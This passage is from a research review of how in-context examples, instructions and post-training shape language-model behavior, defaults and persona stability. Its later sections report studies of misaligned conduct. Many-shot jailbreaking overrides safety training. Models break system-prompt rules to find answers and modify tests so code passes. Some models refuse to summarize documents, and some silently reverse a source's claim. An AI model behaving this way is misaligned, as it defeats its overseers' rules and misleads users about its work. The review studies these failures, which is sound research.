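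These high figures come from a fairly easy kind of prediction. The fitted equation was tested on new steering strengths, but only for personas already used to fit it. The result doesn't show that anyone could predict the threshold for an untested persona, or use behavior measured with ten examples in the prompt to predict behavior with a hundred. Correlations also tend to be high whenever both curves rise from near 0 to near 1 at about the same point. A test on traits that models are already inclined to show, such as an interest in science, gave a lower correlation of 0.87.

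The equation also describes averages, and Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits them better than it fits the raw data. A crossover point of 15 means that the model gives the persona's answer about half of the probability, on average, across many prompts with 15 examples. A particular conversation might turn earlier or later, depending on which examples it contains. The equation covers only two outcomes, the target behavior and everything else. In one task, the prompt systematically swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. The researchers got a correlation of 0.96 on this task, but they counted only whether the model followed the swap.

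Most of the models were small by current standards. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B, where the correlation was again 0.98 and the model began matching the persona after a few examples. This is some evidence that trained character is not more firmly fixed in larger models. Larger models may also recognize more quickly what the examples have in common.

At high steering strengths, the equation no longer fit the answers, which drifted toward an even split even with long prompts. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini.

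### Why suppressed behavior returns

This effect became a serious concern for developers when models began to accept very long prompts. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that the influence of undesirable examples on the leading commercial models of the time grew with the number of examples, following a power law up to hundreds of them. Standard post-training raised the number needed to change a model's behavior but did not remove the effect. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this pattern in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*.

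Arora and colleagues start from a slightly different equation. Suppose a model has learned an unwanted pattern, with prior probability ρ⁺, and an acceptable alternative, with prior ρ⁻. The unwanted pattern gives probability P⁺ to each example in the prompt, and the alternative gives it P⁻. After n examples, their law implies

log-odds of the unwanted pattern = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·log(P⁺/P⁻)

where K allows for examples that are more or less informative. The first term does the work of b. Evidence accumulates in a straight line here, without the discount α, but the division between a prior and a rate of learning is the same. Post-training might lower the prior on the unwanted pattern, or it might damage the model's knowledge of that pattern, which is what P⁺ represents. Only the second would make examples less effective.

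They trained toy networks on text from five artificial generators and then fine-tuned them on text from one, which let them separate changes in the prior from changes in the networks' knowledge of each generator. A small amount of fine-tuning moved the prior sharply toward the favored generator and left most of the knowledge of the other four intact. More fine-tuning damaged that knowledge too, though larger networks needed more of it before they stopped picking up the other patterns from examples. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs instead altered more of what the networks knew, and even reduced the probability they gave to text from the favored generator.

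The comparison closest to a real assistant used the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training lowered the prior for harmful replies and undesirable personas, but as the number of examples grew, the estimated probability of the unwanted pattern approached its maximum in both versions. In the crossover formula, post-training made b more negative and left γ largely unchanged.

If so, the threshold can be high but is always finite. With the invented values used earlier, a prior of b = −40 would make rudeness so improbable that no user would ever see it by chance, but N* would be only about 680 examples, which fit in a modern context window. No experiment has tested the formula with that many examples, so the number only illustrates how slowly a stronger prior adds protection. To stop examples from working altogether, training would have to reduce γ to nearly zero, or the developer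 would have to rely on safeguards outside the weights.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. First, Arora and colleagues compared their law with three formulas that make no Bayesian assumptions, using seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and the average errors were nearly the same, from 0.160 to 0.168. They do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners, yet their conclusion that post-training lowers the prior and leaves the knowledge intact depends on interpreting numbers fitted under the Bayesian law. Second, they suggest that the knowledge may stay intact simply because post-training uses so little computation compared with pre-training. Post-training with much more computation might reduce γ as well, as heavier fine-tuning did in the toy networks.

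### Tests on newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 generally confirms that examples in the prompt can override trained behavior in capable models, but it gives less support to the idea that models update as Bayes' theorem requires.

*MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and let models infer the new rules from worked examples. With no examples, models scored about 20 percent, which is how often the ordinary answer was also right under the new rules. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano improved steadily with up to about 32 examples, then leveled off. Two very small Qwen models showed no clear improvement, even with as many as 512 examples.

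Small models give mixed results when examples reverse familiar labels, for instance by marking favorable film reviews as negative. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they gave the reversed label only 52 to 53 percent of the time on two sets of reviews, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested learned flipped labels to some degree on tasks that depend on understanding the given text, with the largest gains in models that use attention throughout. The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement. In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B needed substantially more examples to swap labels than to adopt a persona, so a model that stays near 50 percent may not have seen enough.

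More examples do not always help, however. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gave models that process images and text up to 32 examples that conflicted with what they had learned. Performance generally improved with more examples, and larger models improved more. But Qwen3.5 4B got better with 4 examples and worse with 16, perhaps because examples containing images can make a prompt extremely long. The crossover formula does not account for this decline, because it assumes that another consistent example can only increase the log-odds.

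One narrow kind of trained prior also appears to weaken as models grow. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how much models rely on the overall frequency of words when predicting text. Larger base models did so less, and versions with extra training in reasoning or mathematics did so even less. Word frequency is very different from manners, but the result is consistent with Llama-3.1-70B needing fewer examples than the smaller model in its family.

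Whether any of this is Bayesian depends on how strict the test is. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities were coherent and, for problems with a correct answer, whether they matched it. It found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns of conversation. The larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, accumulated the evidence better, but their updates only occasionally matched the Bayesian answer.

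*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) compared models with an ideal predictor that weighs a written description of a task against examples of it. When they reasoned in writing before answering, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B came close to the ideal, while Opus 4.6 without reasoning fell short. The models also relied less on a description when the examples contradicted it, as long as the prompt specified what would be true if the description was wrong. Because the description and the examples were both in the context, this is evidence that models can weigh two pieces of text sensibly, but it doesn't show how they would weigh text against a prior set by training.

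These findings are compatible with the smooth curves that Bigelow and colleagues observed. An average over 100 prompts can follow an S-shape even if most of the individual updates are wrong. The fitted parameters can also hide a consistent error, since a model that gave every example half the correct weight would still fit the equation, with a smaller γ. The formula is probably best treated as a description of how behavior changes with examples, leaving open whether anything inside the model resembles Bayesian inference.

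### A grouping in the weights against one in the prompt

In most of these experiments, nobody knows exactly what the model saw in training, so researchers can only estimate the strength of the prior. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by teaching models facts about made-up things.

People who learn that robins have a certain kind of bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are much less sure about whales. The researchers based their experiment on this habit of reasoning. They invented eight things with made-up names and properties, and mixed sentences about them into the ordinary pre-training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The things formed groups that shared properties, but no sentence named the groups. The models still learned the groups, and extended a property of one thing more readily to others in the same group.

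Three of the things in the conflict test can be called dax, fep and lorp. The training text grouped dax with fep, and the prompt then listed properties that grouped dax with lorp. The test gave dax a new property and measured whether the model extended it to fep, as its weights favored, or to lorp, as the prompt implied. Both models tested, each with about a billion parameters, came to favor lorp as the lists in the prompt accumulated. A handful of repetitions was enough, although the models had learned the original grouping from far more text. In the standard version of the training, the facts behind that grouping appeared in every one of 5,000 batches.

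Changing the grouping by further training was harder. When Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one grouping and then on a conflicting one, the models gradually lost the first and learned the second less well than models never trained on the first. The prompt overrode the old grouping without erasing it from the weights.

This result clearly shows that a little context can outweigh a lot of training, but the trained grouping may have been easy to override. In a separate run, the models' correct use of the groups faded once the facts stopped appearing in the training text. Both were also base models, with no post-training to reinforce the grouping or teach them when to disregard a prompt. A trait that a developer has deliberately trained across thousands of conversations could well take more examples to override.

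### Copying a nearby answer

A model may find the example in its prompt that is most like the question and repeat that example's answer. This is a much simpler way for an example to change the model's output than by changing its estimate of who is speaking.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which copying gives one answer and applying the rules in the prompt gives another. One prompt assigns endings to four meanings: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows three of the four combinations of size and number on invented words, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for the word for many big wugs. The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example produces "wug-or-um".

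Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rules. Yang and colleagues then blocked the models' access to particular words in the prompt, which showed that the two groups were using different parts of it. Hiding the misleading ending had the larger effect on models that copied, and hiding the word for the requested number had the larger effect on models that applied the rules.

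Whether a model copies depends on its training. In OLMo-2-7B, the requested number began to matter more than the nearest example between 336 and 630 billion tokens into pre-training, but the model's accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion. When researchers replaced 3 percent of the text in a further round of SmolLM2-1.7B's training with documents that define endings and then use them, the model's preference for the copied answer fell from 82 percent to almost nothing. Similar training improved other models' scores on this task without making them better at combining rules in general.

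Yang and colleagues studied word endings and draw no conclusions about character, but the same ambiguity affects the persona experiments. A prompt with 128 statements from one persona's questionnaire probably includes one similar to the statement being tested. A model could often give the persona's answer by copying the answer to that similar statement, without becoming more Machiavellian on other subjects. Adding examples makes a close match more likely, so copying alone could produce a rising curve. Bigelow and colleagues balanced the yes and no answers, which rules out constant repetition of one word but not copying from similar statements.

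Asking about something that none of the examples resembles can help show whether a model is copying them or its disposition in that context has changed. If twenty rude exchanges about cooking make an assistant contemptuous when someone asks about vaccines, copying does not easily explain the change. The same is true when narrow harmful examples in a prompt lead to broadly harmful behavior. Another test is to look at the model's actions as well as its answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that material in a long context could shift both the stated beliefs and the behavior of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. However, the models sometimes reported a new view without fully acting on it, and sometimes acted differently while reporting the same view.

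## What instructions and system prompts can change

An instruction can make an assistant rude without giving it rude replies to copy, as twenty rude exchanges in a prompt would. In *DIAL*, a short description of an impolite persona made every model much ruder. A base model may not follow such a description, because in its training documents an answer, a refusal or ten more requests may follow a request. Post-training teaches the model to treat some parts of its context as instructions and to act on them. So a prompt changes an assistant's behavior through the policy for using instructions that post-training put in the weights.

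That policy has to cover disagreements between the people giving instructions, and conflicts between an instruction and something else the model learned to do.

### Whose instructions count

The text in a context can come from several parties. A shop's system prompt might tell an assistant to discuss only the shop's products, while a customer asks for help with homework. A web page that the assistant opens might also contain an instruction to recommend a competitor. Developers handle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's root-level rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text in documents and search results has no authority by default.

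A published ranking of instructions has no effect until the model is trained to follow it. One way to do this is to write conversations in which a lower-ranked instruction contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward replies that follow the higher-ranked one. The training also needs conversations in which the two are compatible, such as a customer asking a shop's assistant to answer in French, or the model might learn to ignore users. Training gives the model a tendency to follow the ranking, but like any learned tendency, it can fail.

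A model may break a rule in its system prompt to complete a task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises in which a model could look for the answer instead of solving the problem. Models tried this in 33.0 percent of tasks when no rule forbade it. A few sentences in the system prompt forbidding it reduced the figure to 18.6 percent, and a longer version that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced it to 8.5 percent.

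The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 took shortcuts in 65.2 percent of tasks without a rule, 8.7 percent with the milder rule and none with the severe one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 13.0 percent under all three prompts. Gemini 3 Flash went from 7 tasks without a rule to 16 with the milder rule and none with the severe one. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so small changes could easily be chance, but a jump from 7 to 16 is harder to explain that way. Nobody asked the models to cheat, so the results show how well they follow a rule that conflicts with a goal. They may follow a developer's instruction more or less well when it conflicts with a user's.

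### How training turns a small preference into a strong default

Post-training often assigns each reply a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring replies more probable. If reward were the only consideration, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring reply every time. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

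KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / p₀(y) ]

Here p₀ is the starting model's distribution over replies to a given context x, and p is the new one. Training looks for the p that maximizes

average reward under p − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The number β sets the pressure. A larger β makes the penalty smaller, so the model can move further in pursuit of reward. To find the best p, define

p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

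where r is the reward and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into (1/β) · [log Z − KL(p ‖ p\*)]. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is at p = p\*. When we compare two replies, Z cancels, leaving

odds after training = odds before training × exp(βΔ)

where Δ is the difference between their rewards.

Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad against their family's wishes, and the starting model is equally likely to favor the job or the family. If advice to take the job earns 0.5 more reward, then β = 2 multiplies its odds by 2.7, and the model gives that advice 73 percent of the time. β = 10 multiplies the odds by 148 and raises the share to 99.3 percent. Even if the starting model had favored the family by nine to one, the share would be 94 percent at β = 10, compared with 23 percent at β = 2.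 The reward gap is 0.5 in every case, and it might reflect only a slight majority among the people who rated the replies, as *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out.

Training adds βΔ to the log-odds. This is the same kind of change as shifting b, the trained prior in the formula for how many examples it takes to outweigh training.

But the objective applies to each context separately. A prompt that says "answer as someone who puts family first" is a different context x, for which the reward might well favor the other answer. If training never includes such prompts, the model's response to them depends on how the weight changes from other prompts carry over, which the objective doesn't determine.

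The simplest guess is that training shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. Suppose the instruction to put family first lowers the log-odds of recommending the job by 4. After training with β = 2, which adds 1, the model recommends the job only 5 percent of the time. After training with β = 10, which adds 5, it still recommends the job 73 percent of the time. On this guess, a model stops following the instruction because its default has become too strong, and only a weaker default or a more forceful instruction can make it follow the instruction again.

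### Default collapse and steerability loss

Dierking and colleagues tested what happens by training models on one side of questions that reasonable people answer differently. The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible actions each, which GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values:

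- accepting or questioning hierarchy
- individual autonomy or loyalty to the group
- predictability or comfort with uncertainty
- achievement or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term benefits
- enjoyment or restraint

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, which they call a pole, making twelve runs. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce the chosen answer, on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on Llama-3.1. RLHF fits a reward model to preferences between answers and then maximizes the objective above. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which they used on GPT-4.1 mini, optimizes the same objective but learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

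They then tested each model on questions it had not seen, including every question about work and family, two topics they had left out of the training. They used a neutral prompt to measure the default. To measure steerability, they described one pole as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception, then did the same with the other pole. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the requested answer both times.

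SFT had two effects. In default collapse, the trained side came to dominate answers to neutral prompts within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. In steerability loss, the models became progressively less able to follow an instruction to take the other side. For Llama-3.1, the averages over the twelve runs were as follows:

| Share of unseen questions | Before training | After SFT toward one pole | After recognition training |
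|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Both instructions followed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Both sides recognized | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The 50 percent comes from averaging runs toward opposite poles, even though the starting model leaned one way on most dimensions. The loss was just as large on work and family questions, so the models had not merely memorized answers to particular topics.

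The DPO runs show most clearly that default collapse can occur without a large loss of steerability. Default collapse was nearly complete at every level of pressure, but steerability stayed above 80 percent at β = 0.5 and fell below 25 percent at β = 20. A developer who tested the models only with neutral questions would have seen almost no difference between them.

With RLHF, the default shifted more as β increased. Llama-3.1 chose the trained side 52 percent of the time at β = 5, barely more than before training, and 92 percent of the time at β = 1,000. Steerability fell during training at every value of β, and faster at higher ones. The researchers also built reward models from divided preferences. When 75 percent of the preferences favored one side, the model trained at the highest β chose that side 93 percent of the time, about the same as with unanimous preferences. With a 55 to 45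 split, the figure was 70 percent.

The multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate how much flexibility the models lost. Training used only multiple-choice questions, and when Dierking and colleagues asked for a few sentences instead, the models remained much more flexible. Another model rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When the models were told to argue the untrained side, their average rating fell from 6.28 to 4.89 after 1,314 training steps, still on the requested side of neutral. At that point, they followed both instructions on only 0.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions.

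The relationship between pressure and steerability is also less simple in free text. After RLHF, the models trained with the lowest pressure (β = 10) were among the least steerable, scoring 4.31, while those at β = 1,000 scored 5.38. Longer training reduced steerability, but higher pressure did not.

### Whether models can't comply or won't

A model that doesn't follow an instruction might be unable to identify which answer the instruction calls for, or it might identify that answer and still give its usual one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To distinguish them, they gave the model the same description of the principle and the same two answers, but asked which answer better matched the principle instead of asking it to answer the question. They counted a question as recognized if the model got this right for both poles. If the model recognized the matching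 answer but didn't follow the instruction, that would be a "won't" failure.

Most failures were of the "can't" kind, with far fewer of the "won't" kind. As the table shows, recognition fell along with steerability, and a model that failed the recognition test on a question rarely followed both instructions for that question.

The researchers then took the fully trained Llama-3.1 models and trained them further on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90 percent after a few updates and ended at 95 percent. The models still chose the trained side by default on 90 percent of questions. Since the default had barely weakened, the instruction must have gained influence, which is hard to reconcile with the guess that a strong default simply outweighs the instruction. The speed of the recovery also suggests that the first round of training had made the opposing view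 harder to use without erasing it, much as Arora and colleagues concluded about the patterns that ordinary post-training suppresses.

The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may partly reflect practice on a closely related task rather than recognition itself. The default also wasn't preserved in every run, dropping to 35 percent in the one trained toward short-term benefits. Many of the retrained models put little probability on the two answer letters used for scoring, although steerability still averaged 95 percent among the five that put at least half their probability on those letters.

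The link between steerability and recognition is weaker in a second dataset. The researchers repeated the SFT experiment with political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Before training, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on 46 percent of questions but passed the recognition test on only 13 percent, so it often followed instructions without passing the test that is supposed to measure whether it can. Training toward one group lowered steerability to 31 percent but raised recognition to 33 percent. Recognition training again helped, bringing steerability to 66 percent with the default at 90 percent, so it seems useful even where a loss of recognition doesn't explain the drop in steerability.

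Dierking and colleagues say that their experiments do not describe deployed assistants. They trained models on a single, consistently one-sided signal so that they could attribute any loss of steerability to it. Commercial post-training combines many objectives and values, and it includes extensive practice in following varied instructions, which probably protects steerability. They also cite some evidence of a loss in released models, a comparison by Sorensen and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad set of tasks.

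They also propose a change to the objective that limits default collapse directly. The developer specifies a target, such as an even split between two views, and training adds a second penalty, with strength 1/η, for departing from it. In the example of the job abroad, with β = 10, η = 2 and an even target, the favored answer's share would be 70 percent instead of 99.3 percent. The share would never exceed 73 percent, however large β became. In preliminary tests, a practical version moved the models closer to the target on one dimension while training rewarded one side of another dimension. It is not yet known whether this also preserves steerability.

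### When a trained priority changes the task

A user who asks for a summary wants to know what a document says, even if the document is wrong. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models often fail to report what a source says when they disagree with it. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other contradicted that claim. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even with a separate disclaimer.

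Every post-trained model tested was less faithful to documents it disagreed with than to those it agreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarized 66.7 percent of the documents it disagreed with faithfully. Larger models were often worse, with a gap of 26.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 7.2 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The models were nearly always faithful when they agreed with the claim, so this looks much more like "won't" than "can't" in the terms used above.

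Some of these failures could do much more harm than others. On safety-related documents, Claude typically failed by refusing to write a summary, which a user would notice. It did this in 46.6 percent of cases. A 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model trained with DPO wrote summaries stating the opposite of the document's claim in 46.9 percent of cases, with no sign that it had done so. Before the DPO stage, the same model did this in only 6.2 percent of cases.

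Zahraei and colleagues attribute the behavior to post-training, and its jump during DPO supports this. They also claim that safety training is a main cause, but it explains only part of the effect. When they repeated the training of a smaller model without safety data, the gap on safety-related documents shrank by 7.5 points, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2. The documents were also unusually authoritative in tone. When the researchers used 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, models were unfaithful in 37 to 46 percent of direct summaries. They usually softened the claim, and reversed it in only 2 of 4,592 responses.

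A system prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant changed the gap by at most 5 points for almost all models. Zahraei and colleagues take this as evidence that the behavior is encoded in the weights, but the test is weak because the prompt doesn't mention faithfulness. A more informative test was their explicit instruction to report the source faithfully, which improved the models' overall scores by a median of 8.8 points, and by 17.5 for GPT-4o, but made 5 of the 15 models worse. Gemma-3 12B had often reported the claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The new instruction ruled out the disclaimer by forbidding any added opinion or judgment, and the model became less faithful.

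Training narrowed the gap more than the prompt did in the one case where the researchers tried it, but didn't close it. They rebuilt the DPO data with faithful summaries as the preferred responses, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

### When a stricter instruction works

Coding assistants sometimes make a program pass its tests without doing what the user asked. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in two collections of programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description. Any program that passed must therefore have violated the description. They didn't identify the cause of this behavior, but training that rewards models for passing tests is an obvious candidate.

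On the simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with the loosest prompt and 1 percent with the strictest. OpenAI's o3 went from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The loosest prompt told the models to pass all the tests, and the next prompt dropped that instruction. Both models still cheated more than 85 percent of the time, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the cheating. The strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the description, and not to tailor the code to the tests. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable tasks.

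A strict prompt reduced cheating much less on the harder tasks, which involved changes to real software projects with many files. It lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50. All the prompts for the simpler tasks forbade modifying the tests, and the instructions for the harder tasks discouraged it. Yet on the harder tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by modifying them. A long task gives a model many chances to depart from an instruction, and repeated failure may make this more likely. Across all the models, allowing several attempts with feedback raised the cheating rate on the harder tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

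Zhong and colleagues also gave models a way to flag a faulty task for a human and end the attempt. With this option, GPT-5's cheating on the harder tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. These results and Gemma's disclaimers suggest that an instruction may work better if it gives the model an acceptable way to handle the conflict than if it only prohibits the model's usual response.

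These results make it hard to infer from a high rate of bad behavior that the weights have fixed that behavior. Changing a few sentences of the prompt sharply reduced GPT-5's 92 percent rate. Its lower rate on harder tasks, 66 percent, fell only to 54 percent with stricter wording, but it fell to 9 percent once the model had another option.

### What stays recognizable across prompts

Some features of a model's writing remain even when it follows instructions correctly. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of replies to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each reply. It was right 97.1 percent of the time on replies not used in its training, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

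The researchers also tested four smaller assistants with added instructions. The classifier identified the assistant behind a reply 96.3 percent of the time under ordinary prompts, 93.0 percent when the prompt asked for one short paragraph, and 91.4 percent when it asked for plain text without formatting. Shuffling the words of a reply barely affected accuracy, which means that much of the signal is in which words a model uses. But accuracy also stayed above 90 percent after another language model rephrased or translated the replies, which suggests that the models differ in content as well. The sampling method was much harder to detect. When the researchers generated replies from one model with two sampling methods, a classifier could tell them apart at most 59.6 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing.

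Small differences between models can be enough for high accuracy. If each word shifts the log-odds between two models by only 0.02 on average, the shifts from 400 independent words would add up to 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. No reader would notice any one of those word choices. The instructions were also mild. Asking a model to write as a particular character, or to imitate another model, would be a much harder test of whether its style persists.

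Models can be easy to tell apart and still give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies per request from each model. They scored how similar two replies were, with a maximum of 1, by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. Replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

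Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated prompts, but any two metaphors about time will share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two replies answered the same prompt with different ideas. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither team compared the models with people answering the same prompts, so we can't say whether the models are unusually repetitive.

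Models compared time to a river in 80.5 percent of the replies that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 percent of a set of replies from the original study. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and the remaining replies compared it to many other things, including a glacier, a candle and a pickpocket. The models made these comparisons without any special request, so a prompt can make them more common, and Schaeffer and colleagues report that prompting reliably increased the measured variety. Jiang and colleagues had found that a sampling method designed for diversity left most replies very similar, and they recommend changing training so that users don't have to ask for variety.

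An analysis of variance would attribute almost none of the river metaphors to the weights, because swapping one model for another seldom changes the answer. The same problem arises in Lewontin's case of a population in which everybody carries the same gene. The models may share the preference because they were trained on similar data or on one another's output, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. Either way, the preference is a default in each model's own weights, and a user can override it by asking for something else.

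## How stable a trained character is across conversations

Developers worry about changes in an assistant's character that nobody asked for, which researchers call persona drift. For example, an assistant might explain vaccines courteously in a fresh conversation but contemptuously after two hours of debugging, although nothing in the debugging called for contempt. An assistant that changes a metaphor or plays a sneering villain in a story at the user's request is not unstable. Such role-play can turn into drift if the villain's contempt carries over into the assistant's answer to the user's next question, about a tax return, or if the assistant keeps sneering after the story has ended.

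A character is stable across conversations if p(B | x; w) stays about the same when x changes in ways that shouldn't matter to B. Deciding which changes those are takes judgment. Almost everyone would agree that a chat about chess shouldn't alter an assistant's values, but perhaps a good argument should.

### Values after small talk

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unrelated small talk changes the values that models express. Each of 21 models talked to a copy of itself instructed to act as a human user. The opening message set the topic: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three messages, the model answered an item from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which psychologists use to score ten basic values such as tradition, security and benevolence. The researchers returned to this point in the conversation for each of the 40 items, so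 no answer could influence another.

They then ranked the ten values by score after each topic and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean a model's values ranked in the same order after chess as after poetry. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct averaged 0.84 and Qwen-72B 0.73. The chat version of Llama-2-70B reached 0.47 and its base version 0.17. Every post-trained model was more stable than its base version, as one would expect if post-training gives a model a default character.

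Models played assigned characters inconsistently. Kovač and colleagues had models play 60 figures from Tolkien's novels and 50 real people, and checked whether the figures kept the same order on each value across conversations, for example whether Gandalf always valued benevolence more than Saruman did. The best model's average correlation was 0.43 for the fictional figures and 0.50 for the real ones, and longer conversations lowered stability further. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. A low correlation can also mean that the model gave all the figures similar values, rather than that their values changed between conversations.

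All of these models are now old, and later work gives reasons to distrust value questionnaires. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found that models' answers to value questions depended heavily on the prompt and the order of the options under all three scoring methods it used. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that values measured by questionnaire often differ from those a model shows in open-ended interaction.

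Answers also vary when nothing in the context changes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) ran the same subjective questions, which asked for a fitting emoji, five times on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Even with little sampling randomness, the models answered more than half of them inconsistently, while their answers to mathematical problems stayed the same. So part of the difference between a model's values after chess and after poetry might have appeared if the researchers had asked twice after chess. Random variation of this kind lowers the correlations, but a habit of picking the first option could raise them if the options came in the same order after every topic.

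### Locating the assistant among other characters

Researchers can use a model's activations to track its character through a conversation without stopping to ask it questions. *The Assistant Axis* used activations to locate the default assistant among the many characters a model can play.

Claude Sonnet 4 helped the researchers list 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations at a middle layer of the network over the remaining answers to get one vector, a long list of numbers, for each role. They made another vector from answers each model gave as itself.

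Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles, although each vector contains thousands of numbers. The first direction ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as reviewer and consultant. Its makeup was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

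The default assistant lay almost at the end of this first component. If 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the nearer one, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components. The researchers therefore defined an Assistant Axis directly:

v = average activations as the default assistant − average activations in the other roles

A response's position on the axis is the projection ⟨h, v⟩ of its activations h onto the axis direction v. This projection is large when h points in the same direction as v.

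A different list of roles would have produced somewhat different components. The contrast between ghosts and consultants could not have appeared if the list had contained only professions. But the researchers got a similar first component when they replaced the roles with 240 traits. It ran from flippant and bitter to calm and methodical.

Of the three models, only Gemma had a base version available for the same analysis. When the base model processed answers written by the post-trained version, its principal components were nearly identical to that version's. Pre-training apparently supplies most of this map of characters, and post-training determines the assistant's place on it. That fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines a character the model could already portray. However, the comparison only shows how the base model represents characters in a text. Steering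 gives some idea of which character it would write as. When the researchers steered two base models along the axis and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the models more often described helpful professions such as therapist and consultant, and less often a religious purpose.

### Conversations that cause drift

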